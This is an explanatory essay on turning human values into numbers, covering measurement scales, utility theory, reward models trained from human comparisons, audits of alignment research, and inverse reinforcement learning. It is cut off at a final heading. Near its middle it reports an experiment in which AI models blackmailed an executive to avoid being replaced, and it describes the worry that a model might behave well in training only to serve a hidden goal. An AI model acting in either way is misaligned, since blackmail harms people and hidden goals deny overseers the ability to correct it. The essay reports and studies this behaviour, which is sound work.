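# The problem of quantifying human values: what people leave unsaid, what modellers choose, and whose values result

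## What does it mean to measure a human value?

The problem of quantifying human values is the difficulty of turning what people care about into something a computation can use, such as a list of variables, a set of weights or a learned score. It arises in economics, where analysts compare policies by their effect on welfare, and in health care, where authorities decide which treatments to fund. It also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that acts on people's behalf needs a formal stand-in for what they care about. This stand-in is an approximation, whether a person wrote it by hand or a program learned it from data. AI researchers call the effort to make systems act according to human values "value alignment".

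A value is something, such as fairness, health or honesty, that a person or group holds to matter in itself and uses to judge options. A preference is a ranking of one option over another; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations. A commuter may prefer the train to the car because she values clean air, because she has always taken the train, or because she misread the price of parking, but the ranking is the same in each case. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Someone who has only the function can recover the ranking but not the reason for it, and so cannot tell whether it reflects a value, a habit or a mistake.

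Developers who want a system to respect values can use value specification, in which someone writes down the values the system should follow, or value learning, in which the system infers them from people's choices, ratings or words. Machine ethics has long had a similar division. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) credits an early review by Wallach and Allen with separating top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods. Hybrids are common in practice. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Those three words are a very short specification, and developers have largely left raters to decide what counts as harm and how much help outweighs it.

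### Scales of measurement

Aristotle listed justice among the qualities and not among the quantities. A quality, on his account, admits of more and less but not of equality. Hotness was on the same list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts, and hotness did become measurable, because the volume of a column of mercury rises and falls with it. Anyone who hopes to repeat the feat for justice needs a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in place of the value, and some reason to believe that the two move together. (Psychologists discuss that second requirement under the name of construct validity.)

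Scientists were already disputing in the 1930s whether anything in the mind could be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. Their test case was a scale of loudness. One member argued that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what adding two sensations together would mean. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped to build the loudness scale, thought the dispute was about the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined it broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind of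 scale determines which arithmetic makes sense.

A nominal scale, the loosest kind, uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, but its zero is a convention, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so only the unit is left to choose, and it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another.

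Surveys of what people value mostly produce ordinal data. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7. Averaging the answers treats these steps as equal. Stevens thought this was strictly improper but tolerated it because it often led to fruitful results. He wrote that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps differ in size. Later theorists were more critical of his definition of measurement as assigning numbers by rule. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, objected in 1997 that the only rules that should count are empirically testable laws about the attribute itself. By Luce's standard, having a consistent procedure for numbering policies by fairness would not be enough to show that fairness is a quantity.

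### Utility and the strength of a preference

Economists and decision theorists asked when numbers can represent a person's preferences, rather than how to measure fairness or health itself. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A).

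Completeness and transitivity are both open to doubt when a choice involves several values. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people who can read and two more people who reach the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must rank these outcomes, and such gaps are more likely when the values are incommensurable, the philosophers' term for having no common unit. Transitivity can fail if someone compares three cars in pairs, judging the first pair by speed, the second by safety and the third by beauty. The usual reply is that such a person would pay for a series of trades that left her with the car she started with and less money. Whether completeness holds also depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic, because a person who has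 to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made such a judgement.

An ordinal function is of little use for comparing gambles. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the same preferences among them. The second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

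Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, remedied this by measuring preferences with gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A researcher offers her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The two sets of numbers carry the same information, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

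That procedure assumes that people judge a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the assumption from conditions on preference. If a person's preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, then there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Her preferences determine u except for its zero and its unit, so u measures utility on an interval scale for one person.

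The two further axioms are continuity and independence. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between a worse and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. This rules out values with absolute priority. For example, a person who would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars violates it. Defenders of the axiom point out that most people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed. Independence requires people to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people do not. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain sum. Offered either a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, they take the chance of the larger prize. The second pair is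 the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both choices. The theorem gives no scale for people who choose this way, and whether they are irrational is disputed. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls raised a separate concern that even when a utility function does fit a person's choices, it expresses their attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance.

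The theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose a policy raises Ana's utility by 0.6 and lowers Ben's by 0.5, for a total gain of 0.1. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would represent his preferences equally well, but the total would become a loss of 0.4. Their preferences don't determine which total is right. Two people may even agree on every ranking and every lottery while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the best of a bad lot".

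People still make such comparisons. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone wondering which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. This means comparing differences in utility, as utilitarians must do to add up utilities across people. Rawls's theory of justice, when stated in terms of utility, asks who is worst off, which means comparing levels of utility and needs different information. Harsanyi thought both kinds of comparison were meaningful though fallible. He argued that, in principle, one psychological law relates anyone's circumstances and personal make-up to that person's utility. Nobody knows the law's exact form, so people use rough estimates and go wrong most often about those whose background is very different from their own. If he is right, the common unit exists, but it is not in the preference data, so a modeller has to supply it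 from psychology or guesswork.

### From fairness to a number

Even a good utility function measures only how much a person wants an outcome, so a modeller who wants to measure fairness must do more. A city housing office, for example, might want to score applicants so that it allocates flats fairly.

The office must first settle the concept by deciding what fairness means. It could mean an equal chance for everyone, in which case the office needs only a lottery, or it could mean first come, first served. Suppose the office decides that fairness means priority for those in greatest need. It then has to break need down into attributes, the variables that the model will take into account, and it picks overcrowding, low income and illness. Someone else might have included danger from a violent partner. The office then gathers data by counting people per room from the application form, taking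 income from tax records and asking a doctor to grade illness from 1 to 5. A family that never applied, perhaps because the form exists in only one language, does not appear in the data. This raises the question of standing, which is whose values and interests count.

Finally, the office converts each attribute to a scale from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. Suppose one household scores 0.9 for overcrowding, 0.4 for low income and 0.1 for illness, and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first household ranks higher, by 0.59 to 0.54. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the second ranks higher, by 0.58 to 0.51. Both sets of weights look reasonable, and no fact about either household is a reason to prefer one set to the other.

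The doctor's grades form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the size of the steps between them. The office chose to treat the steps as equal when it turned grade 4 into 0.8. If it had set grade 4 at 0.5, which also preserves the order, the second household would score 0.49 under the second set of weights and fall behind again. An applicant who sees only the final list can't tell that the office made at least one contestable decision like this at each step in calculating the two-decimal score.

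### Scores learned from comparisons

Value learning is meant to spare the modeller some of these decisions by letting people's judgements set the numbers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. They begin with a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to score any response. They then adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and error so that its responses score higher.

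The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

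Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores, like temperatures in Celsius, have no true zero. Their unit comes from how consistently raters choose, not from how much is at stake. If 95% of raters prefer a response because the other contains a spelling mistake, the formula puts the two about 2.9 points apart. If raters split 60 to 40 over whether a response treats someone unjustly, the gap is about 0.4. The spelling mistake then counts for roughly seven times as much as the injustice, even if no rater thinks it should. In the lottery method, a person states how much of one thing she would risk for another. A single choice between two responses doesn't reveal this, and a 60–40 split among people with opposed values produces the same data as one undecided person answering many times.

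Developers who use RLHF also have to make decisions like the housing office's. They choose the prompts, the raters and the instructions to raters. A rater who must pick one of two responses produces a ranking even when she has no settled judgement.

### How alignment papers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, investigated what researchers who use such methods think values are. They started from four influential "seed" papers: one from 2017 that applied learning from human preferences to deep reinforcement learning, two by Anthropic researchers on helpful and harmless assistants, and one from 2022 on training language models to follow instructions. They then gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by number of citations and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94.

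Two of the five annotators, all of them co-authors, read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. These included whether the paper treats values as one dimension or several, as fixed or changing, and as "thin" (purely instrumental and calculative) or "thick" (described within a society's way of life). The first draft of the rubric had no question about whether a paper defines values, because the team assumed that papers would. They added one after a first pass turned up very few definitions.

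The table shows the main results alongside the annotators' agreement on the corresponding question. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
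| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people did the rating. The number was usually below 100, though one project used 13,000. Some papers replaced human raters with language models.

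Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of value from economics without saying so. They argue that fitting a reward model to preferences commits a researcher to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. Some of the researchers they quote would dispute that. One team wrote in a 2022 paper on instruction-following that it had aligned its model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Another said it was deliberately setting aside the hard philosophical questions. Researchers can use a simplified model without believing it. The criticism is stronger when applied to the trained systems, because a reward model that gives each response one number does represent value as one-dimensional, whatever its builders believe.

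Some of the audit's percentages are more reliable than others. Its text reports average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the figures in its table average about 70%, and on three questions (thin or thick, static or dynamic, one value or many) annotators agreed little more than half the time. The findings on measurability and preferences have the most reliable coding. The most quotable finding, that 79% of papers do not define values, rests on a question with a kappa of only 0.22. The rubric also counts values as measurable only if researchers can record them as data with "negligible loss of precision". It is doubtful that nine papers in ten would endorse that claim, and the annotators seem to have inferred the belief from what the papers did.

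The sample is also skewed. All four seed papers are about training systems on human comparisons, so papers that cite them were likely to deal with preferences, and the 82% describes that branch of alignment research better than it describes the whole field. The sample includes nothing published after 2024, and sorting by citations favours older work. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and don't claim that it is complete.

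The review by McKinlay and colleagues gives some independent evidence that definitions are vague. They collected 172 papers published up to November 2023, screening mainly for attempts to define value alignment, and still found the definitions diverse and often shallow. Because of that screening, the review cannot confirm the 79%, and it covers definitions of alignment more than definitions of value. It does suggest that the vagueness extends to papers whose authors were trying to be precise.

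## Why can people not simply list what they value?

A list of what people say they value is likely to have gaps, for three reasons. People forget things that matter to them, even with time to think. Some of what guides their judgement is know-how that they can't put into words. And there may be no finite rule that gives the right answer in every case, so even someone who remembered everything and explained it well couldn't write one down. These problems have different remedies, though discussions of AI often group them together as "the complexity of human values". For example, a checklist can remind someone to mention her health, but it doesn't help with a value that can't be stated completely.

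### Forgetting what matters

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out. They asked MBA students to imagine that they had not yet chosen a school, and to list every objective relevant to the choice. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, which included "personal growth potential" and "geographic location". Next they matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked, and finally they ranked their top ten. A ticked objective without a match was one that the student recognised as relevant but had failed to list.

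Of the 84 students, 62 completed the task correctly. On average, they had come up with 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed another 7.6. Although all the students had recently made this decision in real life, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed their most important one.

The students had ranked the objectives straight after seeing which ones they had missed, which might have influenced the ranking. Bond and colleagues therefore put a week between the two steps in a second study, which had 70 usable responses. This time 35% had missed their top objective and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. A third study followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they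 later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, the missed objectives averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed themselves.

People may tick items on a long list because they sound sensible, so the studies may exaggerate how much people leave out. To check, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the third study's ratings. It averaged only 2.9, so the students weren't approving everything they saw. But reading a well-phrased objective could still have made students feel that it had mattered to them all along, since people's answers about values can be unstable in this way. Lenient matching caused an error in the other direction. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts, which made the original list look more complete than it was. The exact proportions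 are therefore rough, but only a very large bias could account for so many omissions.

Keeney had seen something similar as a consultant in the 1990s, when he interviewed 12 executives of a new software company, Seagate Software, for about an hour each. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, then sent each of them a draft list to correct. The pooled list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. The executives agreed as a group that the pooled list was what the company wanted. But they did not each mark which objectives they agreed with, so part of the gap may reflect differences of opinion rather than omissions.

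Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. They first asked students why they had left so many objectives off their lists for buying a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described not thinking hard enough. In the main experiment, the researchers asked 295 MBA students for their internship objectives. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six prompts to try again.

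| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually miss half, then "add any" | 2.77 |
| Same warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 |
| Same warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 |
| Same warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 |
| Same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |

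Most of the gain came from convincing people that their list was incomplete. Setting a numerical target helped further, and the extra objectives were as important to the students as the original ones. Giving examples did not help. In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before they started later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, against 7.9 for students who saw none. Similarly, memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

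Even after the best prompts, people found many more objectives when shown a full checklist of about 30 items. But a checklist omits anything its writers also forgot. A language model can now draft suggestions on the spot. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat system with which 21 people taught a simulated apple-picking agent to be "respectful". Each person watched short clips of the agent and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. The model then suggested which feature the person might be relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and proposed others, such as whether it stole apples. The participants' definitions varied widely, and the system predicted each person's judgements more accurately than the baseline systems did. Users give their own reasons before the system offers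 any, which is the order that the 2010 results favour. However, when a user accepts a suggestion, nobody can tell whether she already held that value or adopted it because the system suggested it.

### Know-how that resists words

In the poster survey, 6% of the students gave a different reason for their omissions, which was that they could not put their objectives into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, thought this difficulty was very common. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His main example was that someone can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers and be unable to say how. Polanyi explained this by separating what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. A pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music, and is likely to stumble if she starts attending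 to her fingers.

Moral judgement plausibly sometimes works the same way. A nurse who waits for a patient's daughter to arrive before giving him bad news may be able to say only that it wasn't the right moment. She may have relied on his tone of voice or the way he held the bedclothes without noticing either separately. These would be tacit considerations, which affect her judgement although she can't state them. A reminder or checklist of objectives is unlikely to bring them out.

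Polanyi's argument leaves open the possibility that someone else could state what a person knows but can't say herself. In an earlier book he worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given angle of imbalance, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride, but an engineer could build it into a machine. Polanyi also noted that police let witnesses who can't describe a face choose from pictures of noses and mouths. Like the students with their master list, these witnesses can recognise what they can't describe. Asking people for a list therefore fails to capture their tacit knowledge, but other methods might.

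It is hard to say how much of what people value is tacit. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that most of it is, because evolution has given humans layers of mechanisms, such as taste, pain, fear and attachment, that sort good from bad without language. This is convincing for the dislike of bitter tastes but less obviously so for fairness, and he offers no measurement. One of his examples is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. But Midas could easily have said that he wanted to eat, so he is a better example of forgetting a value than of being unable to state it. The survey's figure of 6% is no better as an estimate, because people may not notice considerations they have no words for.

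### Whether any rule could be complete

The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that even someone who remembers everything she values, and can put all of it into words, could not turn it into a set of rules. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of ethics. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. In McDowell's version, however carefully someone drafts a code of kindness, a case will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong. She can add an exception, but she sees the need for it by using the same sensitivity that the code was supposed to replace.

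To support his view that no code of rules can fully capture what people value, McDowell used an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is carrying on as before. Giving him another formula would not settle the matter, because he could misread that too. People agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. This is a good reason not to expect a rule behind every competent judgement, but it proves little about whether values can be computed, because it applies equally to arithmetic, which calculators do without difficulty. McDowell's view therefore depends on the claim that any code will meet cases it gets wrong. The failure of every code so far is evidence for that claim, though not proof.

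Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, gave a reason why they might never run out. Particularism is the view that there are "no exceptionless principles" of the kind moral theorists look for, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* puts it. Dancy argued that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if I discover that you stole it from a library. This is a problem for any score that adds up attributes with fixed weights. The housing office's formula assumed that overcrowding always adds the same amount to a household's priority. Perhaps it shouldn't count if the household is overcrowded because it has taken in paying lodgers.

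The office could reply by adding a condition about lodgers. Dancy's critics argue more generally that reasons that vary with context are compatible with principles, as long as the principles mention the context. The conditions would soon become unmanageable, because twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰) and nobody could write down a verdict for each. But that number is finite, so it shows only that codification is impractical. To show that codification is impossible, Dancy needs the further claim that the list of relevant conditions has no end, which doesn't follow from the example of the book.

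Another objection to Dancy is that people need principles in order to predict one another. A review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his answer with two characters. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles. Patty accepts none, but she is also predictable because she reliably weighs the reasons in each case. That is a fair answer, and it matters for value learning. If others can predict Patty, there is a pattern in her judgements, and a program might learn it from examples even if nobody can state it.

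Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam found a related difficulty in moral vocabulary. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams discussed "thick" concepts such as cruelty, courage and treachery, which both describe an action and evaluate it. (The audit by Smart and colleagues used "thick" more loosely.) Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), denied that anyone can split "cruel" into a neutral description and an expression of disapproval. Surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics without being cruel, and someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person to waste her talent may be very cruel even if the victim never suffers. If cruel acts have nothing in common except their cruelty, no neutral proxy will pick them out.

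Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion, that a person who didn't share the outlook behind a thick concept could not apply it to new cases. Opponents such as R. M. Hare replied that an outsider can learn how a community uses a word without endorsing the evaluation it carries. Language models are evidence for Hare's view, at least on the surface, because they learned from people's use of "cruel" to apply it sensibly to situations that nobody has described before. This doesn't show that a neutral proxy would work, however, since the text they learned from is full of evaluations.

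Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a claim he calls the complexity of value, which is more modest than McDowell's. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that your mother is inside a burning building and that you have a device that grants wishes literally. You wish for her to be further from the centre of the building, and an explosion throws her out. You also wanted her to be alive and unburned, and to meet a long series of other conditions that you would never think to mention. Yudkowsky measures this complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce all the judgements you would make. He argues that this length is finite because your brain is finite, but that this "does not make it small".

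If Yudkowsky is right about finiteness, some program would reproduce any one person's judgements, since a perfect simulation of her brain would do it. That program would also reproduce her prejudices and mistakes, whereas McDowell was asking for a rule that gives the correct answer, so the two claims can both be true. In practice, both lead to the same advice, which is not to try to write the rule by hand.

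### Learning a pattern that no one can state

The alternative is for a program to learn the rule from examples. *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a comparison from the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. No programmer could write down a rule for recognising cats in photographs, but a program can learn one from labelled pictures. The agenda suggests that a program might learn human intentions in a similar way. Such a program learns a finite rule, made up of millions or billions of numbers, that no person could state or follow. If this approach succeeded, McDowell's thesis could still hold for rules that people can use, but it would be a much weaker objection to value learning.

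The comparison holds only if the examples contain the relevant information. A photograph of a cat shows the cat, but in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that the examples used to train chatbots often lack what the rater was responding to. They start from the idea that values are "situated", meaning that what a value requires depends on who applies it and in what circumstances. People who care equally about preventing hate speech disagree over whether a sentence blaming immigrants for every problem counts as hate speech. The same idea of fairness also requires different things in different settings. A lender may need to avoid approving loans that will push people into debt, while a hospital may need to avoid missing diagnoses. And people differ in how much free speech they would give up to reduce hatred.

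Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually records a rater's choice but not her reasons or her circumstances. Arzberger and colleagues describe a hypothetical rater who asks for advice on stress. One response offers practical techniques and the other offers sympathy. She chooses the sympathetic one because she is under acute stress, but her choice trains the reward model to score sympathy higher in general.

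The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section gives a rough measure of the distortion. Suppose half the raters are under acute stress and 90% of them choose sympathy, compared with 20% of the other half. A reward model fitted only to the stressed raters would put sympathy 2.2 points ahead, and one fitted only to the others would put it 1.4 points behind. In the pooled data 55% choose sympathy, so a model fitted to everyone would put it 0.2 points ahead, which describes neither group.

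Part of this loss is avoidable. When a user writes that she is panicking, her message contains the missing fact, and a model can learn to respond to it. Arzberger and colleagues propose collecting more such facts by asking raters to explain their choices and describe their situation, and by asking users again once the system is in use. Written explanations will help with considerations that raters had no space to record, but they will help less with tacit ones. Arzberger and colleagues recognise this and suggest drawing those out with techniques from design research and games. Explanations will not make raters agree, either. In the projects the paper cites, agreement ranged from 63% to 77%, and the researchers expect it to fall as the pool of raters becomes more diverse.

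### Whether language models already know

Before any rater is involved, a language model has trained on a huge amount of human writing, which is full of praise, blame, advice and regret. Barnett argued that this has gone a long way towards solving the problem of specifying values, because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that developers could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an average person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thought its abilities should have made researchers at MIRI more optimistic, because they had described specifying values as a hard problem in its own right.

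Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes a system's predictive model from its preferences, meaning what it acts to bring about. He argues that the complexity of value matters because it determines how much information has to get into the preferences. He has since added a note saying this to the essay on wishes. One participant in the discussion defended Barnett by saying that the message can now be short, because a designer can tell the system to ask a language model what is good. Another replied that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is an equally short instruction that nobody thinks solves alignment. A third thought this comparison unfair, because a person on the phone lacks the context and can't keep up, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

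Much of the disagreement was about whether training corrects bad preferences as well as it corrects false beliefs. A defender of MIRI's position argued that it doesn't, because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. A system that misunderstands chemistry will make wrong predictions, but a system that is indifferent to human welfare can be excellent at chemistry. A critic answered that developers control the training and can penalise unkind behaviour as consistently as they penalise wrong predictions. The defender replied that a system with some other goal might behave well in training only because it had worked out that good behaviour served that goal. Both sides would expect to see good behaviour in training, so observing it can't show which side is right.

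Barnett's more limited claim, that models can say which outcomes people would judge good, is easier to test. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. They scored each model on how well it reproduced the spread of human verdicts, so a model could score well even where people disagreed. The models matched people closely only where people largely agreed, and the reasons they gave drew on a narrower range of values. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The best models are now well ahead of those in both studies, and the gaps may have narrowed. But the results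 suggest that "about as good as an average person" was too generous for contested cases, where people most need help.

Text can teach a model some of what people leave tacit, because people write down their verdicts far more often than their reasons, and a model can find a pattern in the verdicts that none of the writers could have stated. Text also compensates well for forgetting, because it pools the concerns of millions of people, much as Keeney pooled those of 12 executives. A model is likely to miss what people never write down, such as whatever the nurse noticed at the bedside.

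Knowing what people would say is still different from acting on it. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats it as somewhat reassuring that models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" very early in their development, but it grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Heylighen accepts that models have "acquired preferences", taken from their designers and users, but denies that they have any values of their own. Neither distinction shows how a given model will behave. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put leading models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, though the scenario was artificial and the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options. Some models first wrote in their reasoning that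 blackmail was unethical, so correctly predicting the human verdict did not stop them.

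## Can values be inferred from choices and judgements?

If people can't list everything they value, a program might be able to infer it from what they do. Fischhoff and Manski (2000), in *Elicitation of Preferences*, write that most economists have refused to ask people for their preferences and have tried to infer them from behaviour instead, in sharp contrast to psychologists. Any such inference also requires an assumption about how people choose. More data on behaviour can't supply this assumption, and the same data can support opposite conclusions under different assumptions.

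### From choices to a reward function

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Suppose a customer buys a slice of cake when she could have bought a bowl of fruit for the same money. If people always choose what they most prefer from what they can afford, she likes the cake at least as much as the fruit. Enough choices at different prices yield a whole ranking, and they can also be checked for consistency. If she buys the fruit the next day at the same prices, she is indifferent, her preferences have changed, or she doesn't always choose what she prefers. But consistent choices don't prove that people choose what they most prefer. A customer who always takes whatever is nearest the till will also choose consistently if the cake is always there.

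Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The program then searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. To apply it to a taxi driver, a researcher would describe the streets and the turns available at each junction, and record which ones he takes. She would then assume that his turns earn the highest possible total reward, and search for a reward function that makes this true. The result might be a small penalty for every minute and a larger one for toll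 roads.

Many reward functions always pass this test. If every action earns zero, for example, no policy beats any other, so whatever the driver does is optimal. Researchers therefore need a way to choose among the candidates, and the early algorithms picked the one under which the driver's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. That is enough for copying a driver on familiar roads, but it may not be enough for outperforming him or for driving in another city, where reward functions that led to the same routes on the old roads can lead to different ones.

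Since people make mistakes, later methods assume "noisy rationality", which means that people choose the better option more often, but not always. For the customer, the usual formula is

P(cake) = exp(β·r(cake)) / (exp(β·r(cake)) + exp(β·r(fruit)))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. The number β describes how reliably she picks what she prefers. A large β means that she almost always does, zero means that she picks at random, and a negative β means that she tends to pick what she likes less. If she picks cake over fruit nine times out of ten, β multiplied by the difference in reward must equal 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). Cake is then 2.2 points better than fruit if β is 1, 4.4 points better if β is 0.5, and 2.2 points worse if β is −1. Her choices determine only this product, not β or the difference in reward separately. Researchers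 sensibly assume that β is positive and conclude that she prefers cake, but her choices alone can't justify that assumption.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

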